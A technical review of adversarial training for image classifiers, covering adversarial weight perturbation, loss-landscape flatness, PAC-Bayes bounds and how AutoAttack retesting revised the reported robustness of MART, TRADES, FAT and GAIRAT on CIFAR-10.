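The weight loss landscape describes how the loss on perturbed images changes as the weights move away from their trained values. A small move raises the loss steeply in a sharp landscape and barely changes it in a flat one. The weights that minimise the training loss differ slightly from those that would minimise the test loss, and this difference should raise the test loss less if the landscape is flat.

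To plot the loss landscape, AWP's developers picked a random direction in weight space, scaled it to match the size of the network's weights, and measured the loss at points along it, running a new PGD attack at each point. Earlier researchers, who had found no clear link between the landscape and robust generalisation, had reused perturbations computed for the original weights. This underestimates the loss, because a perturbation designed for one network does less damage to another.

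Measured with new attacks at each point, the loss landscape stayed flat until the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, and grew sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. The same pattern held for two other architectures, two other datasets and two other learning-rate schedules. TRADES, MART and early stopping all produced flatter landscapes than plain PGD training run to the end.

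### One AWP update

AWP adds a second maximisation to the training objective, over a weight perturbation v:

```
min over θ of  max over v of  average over (x, y) of  [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of  CE(p(x + δ; θ + v), y) ]
with  ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ · ‖θ_l‖  for every layer l
```

Here p(x + δ; θ + v) is the network's output when its weights are θ + v. Each image has its own δ, but the images in a batch share one v.

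The limit on v is relative to the size of each layer's weights because their absolute size means little. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged.

One update has four steps:

1. PGD-10 perturbs the images in the batch, using the current weights.
2. The algorithm computes the gradient of the batch's loss with respect to the weights and moves each layer uphill by γ times its norm. A layer with norm 20 and γ = 0.005 moves by 0.1.
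3. It computes the gradient of the loss again at the shifted weights.
4. It removes the shift and applies that gradient to the original weights.

A one-dimensional example shows why this favours flat regions. Suppose the loss near a minimum rises by c/2 times the squared distance from it, and the weight may shift by 0.1. The worst shift then adds 0.5 to the loss at a sharp minimum with c = 100, but only 0.005 at a flat one with c = 1. AWP would therefore favour the flat minimum even if the loss there were somewhat higher.

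A training step with PGD-10 needs ten backward passes for the attack and one for the weights. AWP adds one more, which is consistent with the measured increase of about 8% in training time. Using five or ten steps instead of one to find v made almost no difference to robustness.

### AWP's results on ResNet-18

AWP's developers compared it with other ways of limiting overfitting, including cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images. They used PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over five runs.

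| Method | PGD-20, best checkpoint (%) | PGD-20, last epoch (%) | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 52.79 | 44.44 | 85.57 |
| With L2 weight penalty | 51.60 | 47.37 | 81.05 |
| With cutout | 52.78 | 50.37 | 80.99 |
| With mixup | 52.87 | 49.76 | 78.76 |
| With AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 82.00 |

AWP added 10.3 points of robust accuracy at the last epoch and 2.6 points at the best checkpoint. About three quarters of its effect was therefore protection against robust overfitting, which early stopping also provides. The gain at the best checkpoint is well outside the variation between runs, and none of the other techniques clearly improved robust accuracy there. However, AWP also lowered clean accuracy at that checkpoint by 3.6 points. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it improved both robust and clean accuracy.

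The AWP paper gives γ = 0.005 for this comparison and γ = 0.01 for a separate case study on the same network, but reports the same numbers for both. It's unclear which setting produced them.

The direction of a weight perturbation evidently matters a great deal. Random perturbations had almost no effect on robustness up to γ = 0.3 and lowered it at γ = 0.6 and above. They had to be 200 times as large to flatten the landscape as much as AWP did at γ = 0.005, and perturbations of that size stopped the network from fitting its training images.

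### What the PAC-Bayes argument shows

AWP's developers justified the method with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee for networks whose weights are randomly perturbed. In words, it says that with high probability

```
expected robust error on new images, at randomly shifted weights
    ≤  robust error on training images
     + average increase in that error when the weights shift
     + a complexity term
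```

The middle term measures sharpness as an average increase in loss. AWP limits the worst increase, which is at least as large as the average, so it also controls the bound. This is a reason to expect flatness to narrow the gap between training and test robustness.

The bound is a weak guarantee, though. Its complexity term is at least 4·√(KL/n), where n is the number of training images and KL measures how far the distribution of shifted weights is from one fixed in advance. If the shifts have a standard deviation of s times the norm of the weights, KL equals 1/(2s²). For s = 0.005, KL is 20,000, and with 50,000 images the term is about 2.5. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out for shifts this small. The argument is also about random shifts, which hardly helped when the developers trained with them.

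A small gap does not guarantee high robustness. Among the methods compared, early stopping had the flattest landscape and the smallest gap but not the best test robustness, because it stopped when robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%. Similarly, AWP's landscape was flattest at γ = 0.02, but robustness fell on both training and test images.

### Later tests of flatness

AWP's developers judged flatness from plots. Stutz and colleagues measured it for a large set of ResNet-18 models, as the increase in robust loss (the cross-entropy on perturbed test images) when the weights shift. They measured the average case with random shifts of up to half of each layer's norm, and the worst case by searching for the most harmful shift within a limit of less than 1% of that norm.

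Robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case sharpness but only 0.54 with worst-case sharpness, the kind that AWP targets. Retraining the same baseline lowered its worst-case sharpness from 6.5 to 5.1, so noise in that measure may explain part of the difference.

| Method | Average-case increase | Worst-case increase | PGD-20, last epoch (%) | PGD-20, early stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
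| Plain PGD training | 1.22 | 6.49 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 2.26 | 44.7 | 49.9 |
| MART | 0.74 | 3.17 | 41.3 | 50.8 |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.27 | 0.70 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| AWP | 0.35 | 2.68 | 49.3 | 51.1 |

AWP flattened the loss landscape on both measures, and its gain of 10.3 points at the last epoch matches the original result. With early stopping, its gain was 3.4 points, and its lead over MART was too small to mean much on 1,000 images.

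Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions, was flatter than AWP on both measures but less robust, and with early stopping it did no better than plain PGD training. It trained for half as many epochs, to offset its extra computation. Flatness may therefore be partly a sign that a method has avoided overfitting the training images, and not the cause of its robustness.

Flatness is hard to measure. Stutz and colleagues doubled the weights of the convolutional layers, which left predictions essentially unchanged. The largest curvature of the loss fell from 1,990 to 505, while their own flatness measures barely changed. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) identifies a similar fault in a practical approximation to another measure, relative flatness, which researchers have used to certify robustness and as a training penalty. AWP's limit on each layer accounts for rescaling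 of whole layers, but not of single neurons within a layer.

Researchers still use and extend AWP. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), on fine-tuning vision-language models, describes it as a second adversary acting on the weights. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) derived a PAC-Bayes bound that drops the assumption that random shifts of different weights are independent. The bound suggests that reducing correlations between weights should improve robustness, so they added a penalty on those correlations.

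In their comparison on ResNet-18, TRADES reached 53.8% accuracy under PGD-20. Adding AWP raised this to 56.2%, and adding the new penalty raised it further to 57.3%, with clean accuracy about a point higher than for TRADES alone. Other changes to the weights can therefore add to the gains from AWP.

In Jin and colleagues' tests with plain PGD training, a smaller gap between training and test robustness again did not mean higher test robustness. Raising the penalty strength from 0.1 to 0.3 narrowed the gap from 6.4 to 5.1 points, but robust accuracy on test images fell from 55.1% to 54.2%.

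## Which gains survived testing with AutoAttack?

The comparisons in the MART, FAT and AWP papers relied heavily on PGD, so some of the reported gains could exist only because PGD missed adversarial examples that a stronger attack would find. When researchers retested the networks with AutoAttack, AWP kept most of its gains, MART lost its lead over TRADES, and TRADES kept a small lead over plain PGD training.

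### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein blamed many overestimates of robustness on two features of PGD, its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy. AutoAttack runs four attacks whose settings never change from one network to the next:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
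- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack, which tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

Auto-PGD adjusts its step size during the attack. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if it kept the step size at the last check and has found no higher loss since. After each halving, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks.

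The trouble with cross-entropy comes from the scale of the network's outputs. The last layer computes a score for each class, called a logit and written z_k, and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient that PGD follows is

```
∇CE = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y  +  sum over wrong classes k of  p_k · ∇z_k
```

If p_y is close to one, every coefficient is close to zero. Suppose the logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Then p_y is about 0.67. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 changes no prediction, but p_y rounds to exactly one and the other probabilities round to zero. The gradient is then zero, so it gives PGD no direction to follow.

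The DLR loss divides one difference between logits by another:

```
DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)
```

In the example, the DLR loss equals −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, with or without the factor of 1,000. It becomes positive once the network misclassifies the image. The version that aims at a chosen class has a slightly different denominator. The choice of loss can greatly change the measured robustness. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests had a robust accuracy of 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% with DLR.

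Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The released TRADES network kept 55.28% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack, 53.10% under the DLR attack, 53.45% under FAB and 59.43% under Square Attack. Its AutoAttack score is 53.08%, so the other three attacks succeeded on almost no images that the DLR attack missed. On another network, FAB found no harmful perturbations, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

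Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks with no random component. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, and the gap was more than ten percentage points for 13. The exception was a network whose developers had already attacked it with 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD variant.

### Reported and retested scores

*AutoAttack*, the page that accompanies Croce and Hein's (2020) code, lists reported and retested scores for released networks. RST trains on extra unlabelled images with the TRADES loss.

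| Method | Network | Extra data | Clean accuracy (%) | Reported robust accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | WRN-28-10 | Yes | 87.50 | 65.04 | 56.29 |
| RST | WRN-28-10 | Yes | 89.69 | 62.5 | 59.53 |
| RST with AWP | WRN-28-10 | Yes | 88.25 | 60.04 | 60.04 |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | No | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 |
| FAT | WRN-34-10 | No | 84.52 | 54.36 | 53.51 |
| TRADES with AWP | WRN-34-10 | No | 85.36 | 56.17 | 56.17 |

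MART's lead of 2.5 points over RST became a deficit of 3.2. (The MART paper gives a clean accuracy of 86.30% for its network with extra data, so the released network may come from a different run.)

The size of each drop depends partly on which attack produced the reported figure. AWP's reported scores already came from AutoAttack, so they did not drop. FAT's reported 54.36% matches the CW score in the FAT paper for the TRADES version trained at a radius of 16/255. That version scored 57.12% under PGD-20, so it lost about 3.6 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack, almost the same as TRADES.

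If the match is right, the table doesn't test FAT's claim about clean accuracy, because FAT had no advantage there at that radius.

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) compared plain FAT with plain PGD training over five runs each on WRN-32-10. It didn't use AutoAttack, but it tested both with PGD-20 and a stronger attack, PGD+, which takes 40 steps from each of five random starts. At the best checkpoint, FAT had 2.2 points more clean accuracy and was only 0.7 points behind under PGD-20, but it was 5.1 points behind under PGD+, at 46.14% against 51.28%. At the last epoch, FAT had 1.6 points more clean accuracy and was only 0.3 points behind under PGD+. FAT therefore improves clean accuracy with little loss of robustness if training runs to the end, but early stopping favours plain PGD training.

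### AWP on wide networks

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* includes AutoAttack scores for five methods with and without AWP. Three use WRN-34-10 and only CIFAR-10 images. The other two use WRN-28-10 and extra data. One of these, pre-training, uses ImageNet as its extra data.

| Method | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | CW (%) | SPSA (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
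| Plain PGD training | 86.07 | 56.10 | 54.19 | 61.40 | 52.60 |
| With AWP | 85.57 | 58.14 | 55.96 | 62.65 | 54.04 |
| TRADES | 84.65 | 56.33 | 54.20 | 61.10 | 53.08 |
| With AWP | 85.36 | 59.27 | 57.07 | 63.85 | 56.17 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.56 | 54.58 | 58.90 | 51.10 |
| With AWP | 84.43 | 60.68 | 56.37 | 62.75 | 54.23 |
| Pre-training | 87.89 | 57.37 | 55.95 | 62.55 | 54.92 |
| With AWP | 88.33 | 61.40 | 59.28 | 65.55 | 57.39 |
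| RST | 89.69 | 62.60 | 60.47 | 67.60 | 59.53 |
| With AWP | 88.25 | 63.73 | 61.62 | 68.72 | 60.05 |

AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 points for plain PGD training, 3.1 for TRADES, 3.1 for MART, 2.5 for pre-training and 0.5 for RST. The scores are averages over five runs with standard deviations below 0.4 points, so most of these gains are clearly real, but the gain for RST is doubtful. AWP also lowered clean accuracy much less here than on ResNet-18, and raised it for three of the five methods.

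AWP's reported gain over TRADES is probably too high. The baseline score of 53.08% equals that of the network released with the original TRADES paper, and that network was trained with a lower weight decay than the AWP runs. Pang and colleagues got 53.83% from TRADES with the same architecture and AWP's weight decay, which would reduce AWP's gain to 2.3 points. The gain over plain PGD training is probably the fairest estimate, because AWP's developers appear to have trained the networks both with and without AWP themselves.

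MART leads the three basic methods by more than two points under PGD-20 but comes last under AutoAttack. However, its PGD-20 and CW scores are identical to those in the original MART paper, so its training recipe probably differed from that of the other methods.

### MART under a shared recipe

The DeepMind study *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* avoids that problem by using one recipe for all three objectives. The figures below are for WRN-28-10. The test combined Auto-PGD with another strong attack, and its scores were within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's on two known networks.

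| Objective | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Clean, extra data (%) | Robust, extra data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| TRADES | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
| MART | 80.51 | 51.93 | 90.45 | 58.25 |

Without extra data, MART matched TRADES in robustness, but its clean accuracy was 2.2 points lower. With extra data, it was no more robust than plain PGD training. Its last place in the AWP table is therefore probably partly due to the recipe, but it no longer has its original lead of several points over TRADES. TRADES led plain PGD training by about one point in both settings, and the standard deviation over ten runs of plain PGD training was about a quarter of a point.

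The setup may have put MART at a slight disadvantage. The researchers chose each checkpoint by its robust accuracy under PGD-40, and if PGD-40 measures MART's robustness inaccurately, they could have chosen the wrong one.

### Why did MART score so well under PGD?

PGD misses more harmful perturbations on MART networks than on comparable ones. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, ran a series of attacks on 17 defences, including these three:

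| Network | PGD-100, five restarts (%) | Auto-PGD with DLR (%) | DLR, each wrong class in turn (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training, early stopping | 55.80 | 54.67 | 52.35 | 52.34 |
| TRADES | 54.98 | 53.66 | 52.53 | 52.54 |
| MART | 55.84 | 52.90 | 50.95 | 50.94 |

Switching from PGD to Auto-PGD with DLR lowered MART's accuracy by 2.9 points and that of the other two methods by 1.1 to 1.3. Targeting each wrong class in turn lowered MART's accuracy by another two points, but it lowered that of plain PGD training slightly more. PGD's particular weakness against MART therefore seems to come from its cross-entropy gradient or fixed step size, not from too few steps or restarts. The DeepMind researchers measured a larger drop for a WRN-70-16 trained with MART and extra data, from 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 to 60.63% under their stronger test.

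SPSA, the attack that doesn't use gradients, had already given a hint. In the AWP table, plain PGD training and TRADES score about five points higher under SPSA than under PGD-20, as one would expect of a weaker attack. MART scores only 0.3 points higher, and it ranks last of the three. MART's developers had asked only whether SPSA could beat the gradient-based attacks, which it couldn't. Comparing the gap with that of other methods would have been more revealing. (If the SPSA score also came from the MART paper, the settings may have differed.)

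The cause within MART is less clear. Ma and colleagues proposed imbalanced gradients as a general cause of overestimated robustness. An attack can succeed by lowering the correct class's logit or by raising a wrong one, and the gradients for these two goals may point in opposite directions. In their one-dimensional example, an attacker can move an input from 0 to anywhere between −2 and 2. The steeper gradient leads to 2, where the classifier is still right, while the weaker one leads to −2, where it is wrong. Their attack therefore follows one gradient alone for the first 20 of its 100 steps, then switches to the combined loss.

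MART was not among the six defences that Ma and colleagues judged susceptible to unbalanced gradients. Their attack lowered MART's accuracy by 1.4 points more than the best comparable attack did, and their threshold for susceptibility was two points. However, MART's gradients were more unbalanced than those of two of the six defences.

The boosted cross-entropy is a plausible cause. Ma and colleagues traced imbalance to training methods that even out a network's outputs for the wrong classes. MART's penalty on the most probable wrong class should have a similar effect, because it pushes that class's probability down towards the others. In a related result from the DeepMind study, switching plain PGD training to attacks that maximise the margin of the strongest wrong class raised its score under a 40-step attack from 53.87% to 54.72% but lowered its score under the strong test from 50.80%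 to 48.79%. That experiment changed the training attack, whereas MART changes the loss, so repeating MART's ablations with AutoAttack in place of PGD-20 would be a more direct check.

### GAIRAT and the scale of the outputs

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) went further than MART in favouring hard examples. For each training image, it counts the PGD steps, κ out of K, at which the network still classifies the image correctly. It then multiplies the image's whole adversarial loss by a weight:

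```
weight = ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2
```

With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that withstands two attack steps gets a weight of 0.9975, about 400 times the 0.0025 given to an image that withstands eight. The reasoning was that a network's limited capacity should be used for images near the decision boundary.

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) reports that reweighting added seven points of accuracy under PGD-20 at the last epoch and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Its authors conjectured from such results that robustness and accuracy need not conflict. They also conceded that GAIRAT does not perform equally well against every attack.

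Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, made one small change to PGD, multiplying the network's logits by ten while computing the attack.

| Method | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-20, logits × 10 (%) | PGD+ (%) | PGD+, logits × 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| FAT | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
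| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

The change made the attack weaker against the first two methods and about ten points stronger against GAIRAT. If we compare the lowest score in each row, GAIRAT is 2.8 points less robust than plain PGD training.

The effect may arise because larger logits concentrate the probabilities p_k on the strongest wrong class, so the attack pushes towards that class instead of towards all the wrong classes at once. This is likelier than the explanation Hitaj and colleagues gave, stronger gradients, because PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so its size shouldn't matter unless it rounds to zero. In either case, the scale of the logits does not affect the DLR loss. Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on this network, but they cite a score of 59% for a GAIRAT network trained with extra data, about the same as RST's.

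### What AutoAttack can miss

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, sometimes find more failures. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with their own, accuracy fell by another 0.4 points on one defence with imbalanced gradients. It fell by at most 0.05 points on TRADES, MART and RST with AWP, so AutoAttack's scores for these methods are probably close to what current attacks can achieve. Networks with random components need a separate version of AutoAttack, and in 2021 Croce and Hein added automatic warnings for when the standard version may be unsuitable.

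### Where the objectives stand now

Since 2020, the leaderboard RobustBench has ranked networks by their AutoAttack scores. Extra data and larger networks have raised those scores far more than new objectives have. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, switching from plain PGD training to TRADES added about one point, and averaging the weights during training added 1.4 points without extra data. Extra images added 7.5 points to TRADES.

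The DeepMind researchers combined TRADES with weight averaging, a different activation function and extra images. They reached 62.80% under AutoAttack on WRN-28-10 and 65.88% on WRN-70-16, which has seven times as many weights. Without extra data, the larger network reached 57.20%, only a point above TRADES with AWP on the much smaller WRN-34-10. In 2023, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* also used the TRADES loss, added 50 million generated images and raised the score to 70.69%.

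Researchers still use plain PGD training, TRADES and MART as baselines, and they still disagree about how to treat images near the decision boundary. GAIRAT gives these images more weight, while FAT attacks them more gently. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how much they matter by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For correctly classified images that an attack could flip within a tenth of the usual radius, it limited the perturbation to that tenth or removed it. Robust accuracy barely changed, and the reduced perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the remaining images greatly reduced robustness.

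This supports FAT's use of shorter attacks on the most vulnerable images, but not on those that take several steps to fool.
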